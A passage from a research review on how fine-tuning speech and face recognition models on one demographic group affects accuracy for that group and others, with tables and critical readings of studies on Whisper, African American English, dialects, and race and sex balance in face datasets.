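Part of the gain that all the Dutch groups shared probably has little to do with demography. JASMIN-CGN contains spontaneous speech and many short sentences, whereas Shekoufandeh and colleagues describe Whisper's training data as including large collections of read speech. Any group's recordings could teach the model to handle the corpus's style, and that would help everyone else in the corpus. (Whether one group's training steps also reduce another group's errors depends on how far the two pull the weights in the same direction.)

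The error rates fit this explanation fairly well. Before fine-tuning, the four error rates ranged from 26% to 42%. When a model fine-tuned on one group was tested on another, the error rate was always between 22% and 29%. Style alone doesn't explain why the non-native groups improved so much more, unless Whisper had particular trouble with short, informal sentences from non-native speakers.

Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) offer more direct evidence in *PAREDA*, for which they recorded an Australian, an Indian and a Chinese speaker discussing research papers in English. Fine-tuning Whisper on GLOBE, a large collection of accented English, made it worse at transcribing these discussions at all four model sizes tested. The medium-sized model's error rate rose from 13.5% to 15.8%. Fine-tuning that model further on the discussions themselves, which total under four hours, lowered the rate to 4.5%.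 But the same three people appear in both the training and test data, so the model may have learned their voices as well as their subject.

They also fine-tuned models on one accent at a time and compared the results with those from fine-tuning on all three. The two smallest models generally did worse, sometimes even on the accent they had trained on: the smallest one's error rate on the Indian speaker went from 11.9% to 12.6% after training on that speaker alone. The medium-sized model improved on all three accents. Each accent here is one person, and the largest model did badly on the Australian speaker after training on that speaker, so these results don't establish that narrow data harms larger models less.

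Recording style matters just as much in a study of Scottish telephone calls. In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Whisper large-v3 on 47 hours of calls to an advice charity in north-east Scotland and another on 46 hours of calls to a housing association in the south-east. They tested both models on about five hours of calls from each organisation and on a public collection of sentences read aloud in various British and Irish accents.

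| Word error rate (%) | Read sentences | North-east calls | South-east calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 3.64 | 33.6 | 22.2 |
| Fine-tuned on north-east calls | 3.98 | 24.0 | 20.8 |
| Fine-tuned on south-east calls | 3.97 | 30.8 | 17.3 |

Fine-tuning on either region's data reduced errors in both regions. With the other region's data, the error rate fell by 2.8 points for the north-east, which started with more errors, and by 1.4 points for the south-east. The difference is in the same direction as in the Dutch table, but as shares of the starting error the two reductions are much closer, at 8% and 6%. The gap between the regions shrank from 11.4 to 3.2 points after fine-tuning on the north-east and grew to 13.5 after fine-tuning on the south-east.

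Torgbi and colleagues take the shared gains as a sign that fine-tuned models may transfer between UK dialects. But both sets of calls are also unscripted telephone conversations, which could also have contributed to the gains. One set covers debt, benefits and employment and the other mostly housing, so dialect may not be the main reason each model did best on its own region.

The small losses on read sentences are partly an artefact of transcription habits. Torgbi and colleagues checked the errors by hand and found many such as "10.30" for "half past 10" or "southeastern" for "south eastern". Correcting for spacing, dates and American spelling closed the gap with the pretrained model on average. Some errors were real mistakes, such as "neutrally assured destruction" for "mutually assured destruction" from one fine-tuned model and "court name" for the name Courtney from another. Torgbi and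 colleagues interpret these as a loss of context, with the models better at Scottish pronunciation and place names but more likely to transcribe what a word sounded like than what made sense.

### Losses outside the trained group

Fine-tuning does more visible harm where the pretrained model already performs well. In *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025) fine-tuned Whisper small on English sentences read by 24 non-native speakers from six first-language backgrounds. They tested it on speakers who were not in the training data and on native speakers' audiobook recordings from the widely used LibriSpeech corpus.

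| Word error rate (%) | Non-native speakers | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 13.77 | 5.78 |
| All weights updated | 12.21 | 7.90 |
| Low-rank modules added to two kinds of attention matrix | 12.32 | 6.32 |

Updating all the weights raised the error rate for native speakers by 2.1 points and lowered it for non-native speakers by 1.6 points. The gap between the groups fell from 8.0 to 4.3 points, but more than half of that narrowing came from worse results for native speakers. Adding low-rank modules, as in the LoRA experiments on faces, helped non-native speakers nearly as much and raised native speakers' error rate by only about a quarter as much. Their placement mattered, since modules in four kinds of attention matrix raised the native error rate to 7.16% and barely helped non-native speakers.

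Bagat and colleagues also left one accent at a time out of the fine-tuning data. When they updated all the weights, the model did worse on the omitted accent than the pretrained model had. When they trained low-rank modules instead, it did better on every omitted accent except Hindi. The same data can help or hurt a group absent from training, depending on the fine-tuning method.

In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper small on 2,671 LibriSpeech chapters read only by men, only by women, or by one of nine mixtures of the two.

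| Word error rate (%) | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 11.69 | 9.07 |
| Fine-tuned on men only | 8.48 | 8.42 |
| Fine-tuned on women only | 7.62 | 9.51 |

Fine-tuning on men's recordings cut women's error rate by 3.2 points, while fine-tuning on women's recordings raised men's by 0.4. The group with more errors again gained more, and training on men alone almost eliminated the gap. Only the 3.2-point drop is convincing. Raising the share of women in the training data from 70% to 80% increased the error rate by 2.1 points for women and 2.6 for men. The change in mixture does not plausibly explain both increases, which suggests that results vary by about this much between training runs. The test included 33 people. ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that 60% to 70% women gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but a repeat of the experiment might well favour another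 ratio.

How much fine-tuning changes the model's weights may matter more than who is in the data. In a later paper, *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn’t a One-Size-Fits-All*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on men and women together, using the Fair-Speech corpus. On that corpus, ordinary fine-tuning cut the error-rate gap between men and women from 8.2 to 3.2 points. On LibriSpeech, it raised women's error rate from 7.3% to 12.6% and men's from 7.9% to 13.1%, and on clinical interviews it doubled both groups' error rates. The gap on LibriSpeech hardly changed, so someone tracking only the gap would have missed the rise in errors.

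They report that balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data improved generalisation. But the balanced model was trained with a learning rate of 0.0000001, a hundredth of the rate used for ordinary fine-tuning. Of their five fine-tuned models, the two with the higher rate did far worse than the pretrained model on all three outside corpora. The three with the lower rate did slightly worse than the pretrained model on LibriSpeech and better on the other two corpora. The lower learning rate could explain most of the improvement they credit to balancing.

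### African American English at Google

An earlier experiment at Google had linked the learning rate to losses in the other group. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) worked with a recogniser for short voice searches, about half the size of Whisper small. The little African American English they had to train on came from interviews and YouTube videos, not searches, so they used it with other American speech to train a classifier that detects African American English. They ran the classifier over a huge store of anonymous searches and combined its scores with the speakers' rough locations to pick out about 8.5 million utterances. A larger recogniser transcribed them.

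Garg and colleagues measured disparity as the difference between the two groups' error rates divided by the rate for mainstream American English. Before fine-tuning, the error rates were 6.5% for African American English and 5.2% for mainstream American English, a disparity of 25%. Fine-tuning at the original learning rate lowered the African American English error rate to 6.2% but raised the mainstream error rate to 5.3%. They attribute this increase to overfitting. Cutting the learning rate to a third lowered the error rates to 6.0% and 5.2%, a disparity of 15.4%. On another test set, drawn from large cities, the mainstream error rate still rose from 4.3% to 4.4%.

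People in the two groups may search for different things, so Garg and colleagues also scored only the two- and three-word phrases that occurred in both test sets. The error rate on these phrases fell from 2.1% to 1.8% for African American English and rose from 1.2% to 1.3% for mainstream English. The improvement therefore extends beyond vocabulary to pronunciation.

The most instructive result comes from splitting the selected speech by region.

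| Fine-tuned on | Mainstream (%) | African American English (%) | Disparity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained) | 5.2 | 6.5 | 25.0 |
| All selected speech, 8.5 million utterances | 5.2 | 6.0 | 15.4 |
| Large cities only, 5.5 million | 5.4 | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| Southern states only, 3 million | 5.5 | 6.1 | 10.9 |

The southern data produced the smallest disparity, which Garg and colleagues cite as evidence for choosing data carefully by location. But the model fine-tuned on it made more errors in both groups than the model fine-tuned on all the data. The disparity shrank because the error rate rose by 0.3 points for mainstream speakers and only 0.1 for speakers of African American English. In the large-city test, southern data again gave the lowest disparity, with the same African American English error rate as the full data and a slightly higher mainstream one. Differences of 0.1 are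 at the limit of the rounding, but these figures give no evidence that southern data alone worked better for speakers of African American English than the full data. It did work better for them than the large-city data, with far fewer utterances, which supports the point about location.

The same classifier chose both the training and the test speech, so the tests left out any African American English that it missed. It found 95% of the African American English in a hand-checked set of 100 utterances but only 31% in the full set of labelled searches. Speakers it missed may have gained less from fine-tuning. Garg and colleagues also didn't test the reverse case, fine-tuning on mainstream speech alone.

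Later work found that the problem persists in released recognisers. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested five models on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Leaving out a form of "to be", as in "she nice", raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than simplifying a group of consonants, as in "tes" for "test", which mainly affected recognition of that word. A comparison limited to shared phrases, like the one at Google, could easily miss errors that come from grammar.

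### Arabic and Indian dialects

With more than two dialects, the effect on untrained groups becomes harder to predict. Özyilmaz, Coler and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Multi-Dialectal Arabic ASR via Whisper Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned separate copies of Whisper small on each of five Arabic dialects, with at most 20 hours of YouTube speech per dialect. Some copies had first been trained on recordings of Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. Dialect training caused clear forgetting in these copies, raising their error rate on Modern Standard Arabic from 45.9% to an average of 58.7%.

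Models fine-tuned on Egyptian, Iraqi or Maghrebi Arabic did worst on the other dialects, while models fine-tuned on Gulf or Levantine, which are spoken in neighbouring regions, did better on each other's dialect. Özyilmaz and colleagues compare the dialect models with one another and not with Whisper before fine-tuning, so a poor result may mean that fine-tuning helped only a little or that it made Whisper worse. Error rates averaged above 80%, so all of these models are far from usable. A model trained on all five dialects was nearly as accurate as the specialised models on their own dialects.

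The distance between two dialects only partly predicts how well a recogniser trained on one will transcribe the other. In *Dialect Matters*, Dhasmana, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) trained a general speech network on one Indian language variety at a time, using one to seven hours of speech, and tested it on many others. Error rates rose with distance on the language family tree, but the rank correlation was only 0.33, or 0.27 when the test covered only dialects. Training on Marwari, a dialect of Rajasthani, worked well for Kumaoni, though Kumaoni belongs to a different branch and a distant region. Training on a dialect also tended to work better for other dialects than training on a standard language, but this correlation was weaker, at 0.20.

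The most dramatic comparison concerns Haryanvi, a variety close to Hindi. A model trained on under two hours of two related dialects had a word error rate of 51%, and adding 100 hours of Hindi raised it to 93%. The model with added Hindi had a character error rate of 145%, higher than the 100% it would have scored by outputting nothing, so the training run may have failed. A comparison for Thethi, a dialect of the Bihari group, is more believable. Training on 15.6 hours of related dialects gave an error rate of 35%, and adding 35 hours of larger languages from the same group raised it to 41%.

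## Experiments that train from scratch on a single group

Training a network from scratch on one group is the limiting case of fine-tuning, in which nothing of a pretrained model remains. Such experiments show how well training on one group carries over to others, but not how much accuracy a pretrained network would lose on those groups after fine-tuning. In the Dutch speech experiments, accuracy improved for every group left out of fine-tuning, which nobody could have predicted from networks trained on a single group. The accuracy of single-group networks is also not a lower bound for fine-tuned ones, because fine-tuning on a few dozen people could leave a network worse than one trained from scratch on thousands.

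### Four networks and four groups

In *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022) trained one network design on 16 sets of faces. Fifteen were the possible combinations of the four complete groups in BUPT-Balancedface. The other was MS1MV3, a general collection derived from MS-Celeb-1M. It includes about 91,000 people, and 76.3% of its faces are Caucasian. The table gives accuracy on RFW, with a separate threshold for each tested group.

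| Trained on | African (%) | Asian (%) | Caucasian (%) | Indian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 89.83 | 78.75 | 86.77 | 86.15 |
| Asian | 71.32 | 89.23 | 81.22 | 79.73 |
| Caucasian | 74.50 | 77.73 | 92.38 | 84.33 |
| Indian | 73.88 | 78.42 | 83.92 | 88.40 |
| All four groups | 94.85 | 94.37 | 96.97 | 95.48 |
| MS1MV3 | 96.75 | 96.42 | 99.02 | 97.32 |

Among the single-group networks, the one trained on the tested group always did best. The network trained on African faces scored 86.77% on Caucasian faces, 5.6 points below the network trained on Caucasian faces. The drop was larger for African faces, where the network trained on Caucasian faces scored 74.50%, 15.3 points below the one trained on African faces. Nagpal and colleagues had found equal drops of about 50 points, but they took their two groups from different photo collections.

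The MS1MV3 network can stand in for a pretrained model. If fine-tuning erased everything it had learned, training on Caucasian faces would lower accuracy on African faces by 22 points, and training on African faces would lower accuracy on Caucasian faces by 12. Ordinary fine-tuning should lower accuracy far less. The estimates may also be too high because MS1MV3 may contain some of the people in RFW.

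### Transfer and difficulty

The 12-point difference between 86.77% and 74.50% could arise because African faces are better training material for other groups, or because they are harder to recognize for a network trained without them. Averaging the off-diagonal cells by row and by column is a first step towards separating these explanations.

| Group | Its network's average on the other groups (%) | Other networks' average on it (%) |
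|---|---|---|
| African | 83.9 | 73.2 |
| Asian | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| Caucasian | 78.9 | 84.0 |
| Indian | 78.7 | 83.4 |

By this reckoning, African faces are both the best training material and the hardest test. But the row averages aren't quite comparable. The African row leaves out African faces, the hardest column, and every other row includes them. A simple model corrects for this by fitting all 12 cells at once:

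accuracy = 79.7 + transfer of the training group + ease of the tested group

The transfer terms are +2.2 for African, +0.6 for Caucasian, +0.3 for Indian and −3.1 for Asian training data. The ease terms are +4.4 for Caucasian, +3.8 for Indian, −2.5 for Asian and −5.7 for African faces. The model matches every cell to within 0.9 points. Training on African faces and testing on Caucasian faces scores 12.3 points higher than the reverse, and 10.2 of those points come from ease and 1.6 from transfer.

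Transfer plays an even smaller role in another set of networks. Gwilliam and colleagues trained 80 networks, five for each combination of four designs and four demographic groups. Their most accurate design scored 82.4% on Caucasian faces after African training and 71.5% on African faces after Caucasian training. By the same calculation, the entire difference comes from the Caucasian test faces being easier to recognize, and Caucasian training data transfer slightly better than African data.

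So the asymmetry between these two groups comes mainly from which group is tested. The network trained on African faces scored 89.83% on the African pairs in RFW, slightly above what the Asian and Indian networks scored on their own groups, so those pairs aren't hard for every network. But accuracy falls most on African faces when the training data leaves them out. The gap in accuracy on a group between its own network and the average of the other three is 16.6 points for African faces, 10.9 for Asian, 8.4 for Caucasian and 5.0 for Indian.

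The sex imbalance in RFW may contribute. Kolla and Savadamuthu used software to estimate the sex of everyone in the test, and it labelled only 1.6% of the African group as women, compared with 26% to 32% of the other groups. The "African" column therefore measures almost entirely how well a model tells men apart.

### Image quality and similarity between groups

Kolla and Savadamuthu offer two explanations for the pattern. The first is image quality. A program that scores the usability of face images gave the African training images the highest average (71.6), followed by the Caucasian (69.3), Indian (68.7) and Asian ones (66.6). They suggest that a network learns facial features better from clearer pictures and can then apply those features to other groups.

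The corrected transfer terms fall in this order, which supports the idea, although four groups would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. Kolla and Savadamuthu also warn that the scoring program may be biased. Image quality can't explain the columns, because the African test images also score highest, yet African faces are the hardest for networks trained on other groups.

They use similarity between groups to explain this. They measured the average cosine distance between different people, sampling 100,000 pairs within each group and between each pair of groups. The distances don't support their conclusion that African faces are the only ones without a neighbouring group. Only the Asian and Indian groups are noticeably close together, at 0.971. Caucasian faces are about 0.999 from all three other groups, so they are as isolated as African faces, yet they are the easiest for models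 trained on other groups to recognise.

Of the three networks trained on other groups, the Asian-trained one did worst on Indian faces, although similarity also predicts that Asian and Indian data should help each other most. Kolla and Savadamuthu noticed a similar exception among the two-group networks, where Indian accuracy was 92.48% after training on Asian and Indian faces and 92.93% after training on African and Indian faces. They attributed this to the poor quality of the Asian images, but a difference of 0.45 points between two single runs could easily be chance.

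### The cost of one shared threshold

All the accuracies so far use each tested group's own best threshold. Kolla and Savadamuthu also pooled the four groups and scored them with a single threshold. The accuracy lost by sharing a threshold is the average of the four separate accuracies minus the pooled accuracy.

| Trained on | Average of four groups (%) | Pooled (%) | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
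| African | 85.4 | 84.3 | 1.1 |
| Asian | 80.4 | 76.9 | 3.5 |
| Caucasian | 82.2 | 79.4 | 2.9 |
| Indian | 81.2 | 79.5 | 1.7 |
| Asian, Caucasian and Indian | 91.7 | 86.6 | 5.1 |
| All four groups | 95.4 | 95.1 | 0.3 |

Using one threshold for all groups raises the average error most for the network trained on every group except the African one, from 8.3% to 13.4%. This network's usual RFW scores are respectable, at 93% to 96% on three groups and 83% on the fourth, but a real system with one threshold would do considerably worse.

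For each network and group, Kolla and Savadamuthu found the threshold distance below which only 0.1% of pairs of different people fall. This threshold was largest for the groups the network had trained on. The network places different people from an unfamiliar group closer together, so a threshold that suits the trained group lets through too many false matches in the others. Single-group training therefore does more harm than accuracies measured with a separate threshold for each group suggest, and the same could be true of fine-tuning.

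### More training data from one group

The gap also depends on how much single-group data a network is trained on. Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, trained 1,224 networks on white adult faces only. They varied the number of people from 2 to 1,000 and the number of images per person from 1 to 300, and repeated the smaller experiments 30 times with different images.

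They tested every network on white and Asian faces and measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random same-person pair scores as more alike than a random pair of different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows how much higher the area was for white faces than for Asian faces, and for adults than for babies aged four to six months.

| Training images | Own-race advantage | Own-age advantage |
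|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.073 | 0.028 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.088 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.164 | 0.124 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.175 | 0.191 |

With fewer than ten images, neither advantage was distinguishable from zero, but both then grew at every step. Results on Asian faces and babies also improved, but much more slowly than results on white adults, so the gaps widened. The same pattern appeared among Dutch speakers after fine-tuning on native children.

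The own-race advantage had nearly levelled off by the last step, but the own-age advantage had not. Extending either trend to modern training sets of millions of images would be rash. The race test was small, with 80 white pairs and 80 Asian pairs. Running 1,224 networks on the same 160 pairs averages out random variation in training, but the results still depend on which pairs were in the test.

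Guy and colleagues did not train on any other race, so they did not test whether doing so would reverse the effect. They cite earlier experiments, including those of Tian and colleagues, in which networks trained on Asian faces recognised Asian faces better than white ones. They also propose, but did not run, an experiment similar to fine-tuning that would introduce other-race faces at different stages of training to test how late a network can still learn them.

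### Whether balanced data give balanced results

Training on one group may favour that group, so Gwilliam and colleagues tested whether using equal amounts of data from every group would correct this. They compared 89 racial mixtures of training data, ranging from a single group to an equal split. Each mixture contained 5,000 people with 18 images each, so adding people from one group always meant removing people from another.

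Gwilliam and colleagues found that training on African faces alone gave more even results than training on equal numbers from all four groups. Kolla and Savadamuthu's figures clearly show the opposite. To make the studies comparable, the table shows Gwilliam and colleagues' variances as standard deviations, calculated with Kolla and Savadamuthu's formula, which divides by three.

| Study and training data | People | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Highest error divided by lowest |
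|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwilliam and colleagues, African only | 5,000 | 76.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Gwilliam and colleagues, balanced | 5,000 | 74.8 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Kolla and Savadamuthu, African only | 7,000 | 85.4 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Kolla and Savadamuthu, balanced | 28,000 | 95.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Kolla and Savadamuthu's balanced network learned from four times as many people as their African-only network, which may explain why its error rates are fewer percentage points apart. More data lowers every group's error rate, and when all the rates are low, the differences between them in percentage points are small too. The ratios of error rates in the last column support this explanation, because by that measure the balanced network is only slightly more even than the African-only one.

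Training set size doesn't explain the whole conflict, however. Neto and colleagues shrank BUPT-Balancedface at random while keeping the groups roughly equal. Going from 28,000 people to 14,000 lowered average accuracy from 94.8% to 91.8%, but raised the standard deviation across groups only from 1.39 to 1.62. Kolla and Savadamuthu's six two-group networks were also trained on 14,000 people each, and their standard deviations run from 1.50 to 6.89. Only the network trained on African and Asian faces, at 1.50, had a lower standard deviation than Neto and colleagues' balanced set of the same size. The two studies used different networks, so this is a rough comparison, but balance seems to help even when the number of people is the same.

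A better explanation is how the two teams prepared their images. In their single-group experiments, Gwilliam and colleagues used the same 7,000 people from each group as Kolla and Savadamuthu, so the size of the training set can't explain why the results differ. Gwilliam and colleagues' Asian-trained network scored 71.8% on Asian faces, below their African-trained network (75.0%) and their Caucasian-trained one (76.4%). Their Indian-trained network also scored below those two on Indian faces. In Kolla and Savadamuthu's table, the Asian-trained network scores more than 10 points higher on Asian faces than any other single-group network.

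The finding that African-only training beats balanced training is probably due more to how the faces were framed than to race. Kolla and Savadamuthu cropped and aligned every face with a detector. Gwilliam and colleagues describe only resizing the images, which would have left the Asian and Indian faces larger in the frame during training than in RFW. A network trained on close-ups will do badly on faces at a different scale, whatever their race. Half the images in a balanced set are then Asian and Indian close-ups from which the network learns little, so replacing them with African faces helps. Nobody has published the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train on a balanced set of 7,000 people with properly cropped faces.

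Chance may also have contributed to it. Twenty-two of the 89 mixtures are close to an equal split, with no group above 30%. These mixtures differ by only a few hundred people, but the networks trained on them have standard deviations ranging from 3.3 to 4.4. The network trained on the exactly equal split, at 4.2, was among the least even.

Accuracy was most even across groups, with a standard deviation of 0.9, when the training mixture was 25% African and 75% Asian. The network trained on this mixture scored between 70% and 72% on every group. It was less accurate than the balanced network on all four groups, and nearly nine points less accurate on Caucasian faces.

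Still, balanced data do not guarantee balanced results. Kolla and Savadamuthu's balanced network made almost twice as many errors on Asian faces as on Caucasian ones. Its standard deviation was 1.13, close to the 1.16 of the network trained on the mostly Caucasian MS1MV3. That similarity is misleading, however, because the MS1MV3 network made 3.7 times as many errors on its worst group as on its best.

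### Removing white faces, and removing others

White faces seem to have a special role in a different experiment. In *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier*, Gong, Liu and Jain (2020) started with all 28,000 people in BUPT-Balancedface and removed white people in stages, leaving the other groups unchanged. Their White, Black, East Asian and South Asian groups correspond to Caucasian, African, Asian and Indian. Unusually, their network has some filters specific to each group.

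| White people in training | White (%) | Black (%) | East Asian (%) | South Asian (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 96.20 | 94.77 | 94.87 | 94.98 | 0.58 |
| 5,000 | 96.53 | 94.67 | 94.55 | 95.40 | 0.79 |
| 3,500 | 96.48 | 94.52 | 94.45 | 95.32 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 95.45 | 94.28 | 94.47 | 95.13 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 92.63 | 92.27 | 92.32 | 93.37 | 0.44 |

Gong and colleagues conclude that white faces help a network recognise people of every group. Nearly all the evidence for this is in the last row. Removing the first 6,000 white people lowered accuracy on Black and East Asian faces by less than half a point each, and accuracy on South Asian faces rose slightly. Removing the final 1,000 then lowered accuracy on each of the three groups by about two points. That is a surprisingly large effect for such a small share of the data, and it comes from a single training run.

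The experiment also lacks a control. Removing any group might hurt performance on the others simply because less data remains. Kolla and Savadamuthu's three-group networks provide the comparison. They leave out one group at a time, as *Frequency Matters* did.

| Group left out | Loss for that group (points) | Average loss for the other three (points) |
|---|---|---|
| African | 11.8 | 1.1 |
| Asian | 8.8 | 0.9 |
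| Caucasian | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Indian | 3.4 | 0.3 |

Caucasian faces help the other groups, but no more than African or Asian faces do. Similarly, when Neto and colleagues removed a random half of one group, the other three lost an average of 0.5 points if that group was African and 0.2 points if it was Caucasian.

The standard deviation in Gong and colleagues' table fell when white faces were left out of training altogether, which they call contrary to intuition. The ease terms make this less puzzling. White faces are the easiest for a network that hasn't trained on them, so leaving them out pulls the best-performing group down towards the rest. Kolla and Savadamuthu's network trained without Caucasian faces was also about as even as their balanced one (1.10 against 1.13), and less accurate for every group. Accuracy on white faces was still higher than on Black and East Asian faces in Gong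 and colleagues' test, but it was the lowest of any group in Kolla and Savadamuthu's.

Experiments that add data avoid confusing the effect of removing a group with the effect of shrinking the training set. Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023), in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, started with training data from one group, added people from the same or another group in steps, and trained a new network from scratch each time. They used three network designs and three face datasets. Adding any group improved accuracy for every group tested. Adding people from the group with the lowest accuracy helped that group most and narrowed the gaps between groups, while adding people from the group with the highest accuracy widened them.

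Hong and colleagues kept all the old data each time they added new data, and recognition did not get worse for any group. Learning about one group therefore does not seem to require a network to get worse at another. Fine-tuning on a single group lacks the protection of the old data. Findings from BUPT-Balancedface and RFW may not generalise, since only one of Hong and colleagues' three collections contained a group whose faces transferred well to all the others.

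The kind of images developers add matters, as well as the group they come from. Gwilliam and colleagues began with 2,500 people per group and ten images of each person. They enlarged one group by 12,500 images, adding either five more images of each person or 1,250 new people. More images of the same people gave the larger gain in all but one combination of training and test group. Adding images of the same Caucasian people improved recognition of African faces almost exactly as much as recognition of Caucasian faces. Guy and colleagues found no such advantage when they varied the number of people in a set of 10,000 images from 50 to 1,000. They trained their networks on far less data, so the better choice may depend on the size of the training set.

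### Which people represent a group

Neto and colleagues dispute that each person contributes equally to their group, as counting people assumes. They averaged each person's scores for resemblance to a racial category, then removed half of one group, keeping a random half, the lowest-scoring half or the highest-scoring half. The table gives accuracy on the reduced group.

| Group reduced | Full group (%) | Random half (%) | Lowest-scoring half (%) | Highest-scoring half (%) |
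|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 93.38 | 91.92 | 89.95 | 92.78 |
| Indian | 94.88 | 94.02 | 93.78 | 94.68 |
| Asian | 94.22 | 92.95 | 93.00 | 93.00 |
| Caucasian | 96.67 | 95.60 | 95.70 | 95.77 |

For African faces, the choice of people made a difference of 2.8 points, about twice the drop from removing a random half. Models trained on the highest-scoring half of the African or Indian group did almost as well as those trained on the full group. For Asian and Caucasian faces, the choice hardly mattered. Some low-scoring people are mislabelled, so the lowest-scoring African half may contain far fewer than 3,500 African people. A developer who fine-tunes on data labelled with one group faces the same problem, because two sets with the same size and label may have quite different effects.

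On this basis, Neto and colleagues reply to Gwilliam and colleagues that the "balanced" set was never balanced. Neto and colleagues' method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average score and removes its lowest-scoring person. With 24,500 people left, the standard deviation of accuracy across groups was 1.13, against 1.39 after random removal, and average accuracy was slightly higher. With 14,000 left, the standard deviation was 0.55, against 1.62 after random removal, and both methods averaged 91.75%. At that size, accuracy was about a point higher than after random removal for African and Asian faces, and 1.8 points lower for Caucasian faces.

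A second version adds up the scores of all a person's images instead of averaging them. With 21,000 people, its accuracy was 94.73%, against 94.79% for the full set, and was more even across groups. Random removal to the same number of people gave 93.85%. But summing the scores favours people with many images, so this version keeps more images than random removal does, and part of its advantage may be unrelated to race.

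### Women and men

Training on equal numbers of men and women also fails to produce equal results. Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, studied identification, in which a system compares a face with a gallery of known people and picks the closest match. They trained several networks on 70,000 images of 3,967 celebrities, varying the share of men from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and tested them on equal numbers of men and women.

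Training on a larger share of men raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women. Removing the last tenth of a group from the training data caused the steepest losses. Keeping even a small share of a group therefore prevents much of the harm, which is encouraging for developers who can mix some of the old data into fine-tuning.

Men and women were recognized with equal accuracy when about 10% of the people in training were men and 90% were women. That ratio isn't an obvious target. For most of the networks, accuracy for women fell slightly once women exceeded 80% of the training set, so the remaining gap closed because accuracy for men fell more.

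Part of the difference existed before any training. Cherepanova and colleagues found that even networks with random weights identified men more accurately than women in a balanced gallery. Something in the photographs or the faces must make the men easier to match, and no choice of training data can remove it.

Imbalance in the gallery also affects the results, often in the opposite direction from imbalance in the training data. These networks rarely confuse a man with a woman, so each extra woman in the gallery mainly adds a chance of misidentifying another woman. Adding people from a group to the training data therefore raises the group's accuracy, whereas adding them to the gallery lowers it. Developers commonly split one collection at random into training and test sets, which gives both the same imbalance. The test then overstates accuracy for a group that is scarce in training, because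 the group is also scarce in the gallery. Extra images of the same people raise accuracy whether they are added to the training data or the gallery, so an imbalance in images per person in both exaggerates the gap. An audit that reuses the developer's own mix of people can therefore hide a bias if one group has more people, or exaggerate it if one group has more images per person.

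## What changes inside the network

Training on a single group favours that group. Drawing on an idea from psychology, many researchers propose that this happens because training spreads the network's representations of familiar faces apart and leaves those of unfamiliar faces crowded together.

### Face space

In 1991 the psychologist Valentine proposed that people represent faces as points in a "face space", where similar-looking faces lie close together. In this space, faces of an unfamiliar race are clustered more densely than faces of a familiar race. A recognition network's embeddings are also points in a space, and researchers can measure the distances between them directly.

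Crowding causes confusion because two photographs of one person never land on exactly the same point. Suppose two people's central points are a distance d apart, and each person's photographs scatter around the centre with standard deviation s along the line between them. The chance that a photograph lands nearer to the wrong person is

chance of confusion = Φ(−d ÷ 2s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is four times s, the chance is 2.3%. Halving d raises it to 15.9%. But halving both d and s changes nothing, so the distance between people means little without the scatter of each person's own photographs.

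Crowding should also make unfamiliar faces easier to sort by race. According to *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography*, people classify other-race faces by race faster than own-race faces, even though they are worse at telling other-race faces apart.

Direct evidence of crowding in people is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. In *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*, Shoura, Liang and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical brain activity while 20 East Asian and 20 white participants looked at 60 faces. They trained a classifier to tell from the recordings which of two faces a participant was viewing, and took higher accuracy to mean that the two faces were further apart in face space. Own-race faces were further apart than other-race faces, but only by 2.8% for East Asian participants and 1.4% for white participants. In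 *Judging the perceptual similarity of own- and other-race faces*, Lall, Mah and colleagues (2024) built a face space from 180 people's similarity judgements and found that own-race faces were no more spread out than other-race faces.

In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found an other-race effect and a human-like face space in networks trained to recognise faces, but not in networks trained to recognise objects.

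### Retraining only the last layer

In *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021) looked for crowding in VGG-Face, a 16-layer network trained to identify 2,622 people. Of the 2,271 people whose photographs were still available, about 87% were white, 9% Black and 2% Asian.

The researchers first replaced the network's last layer, which assigns each photograph to a person, with a new one for 300 people the network had not trained on, 100 from each group. They froze all the other layers and trained the new one on 100 photographs of each person. On other photographs of the same 300 people, the network identified the right person 77.6% of the time, compared with 0.33% for random guessing.

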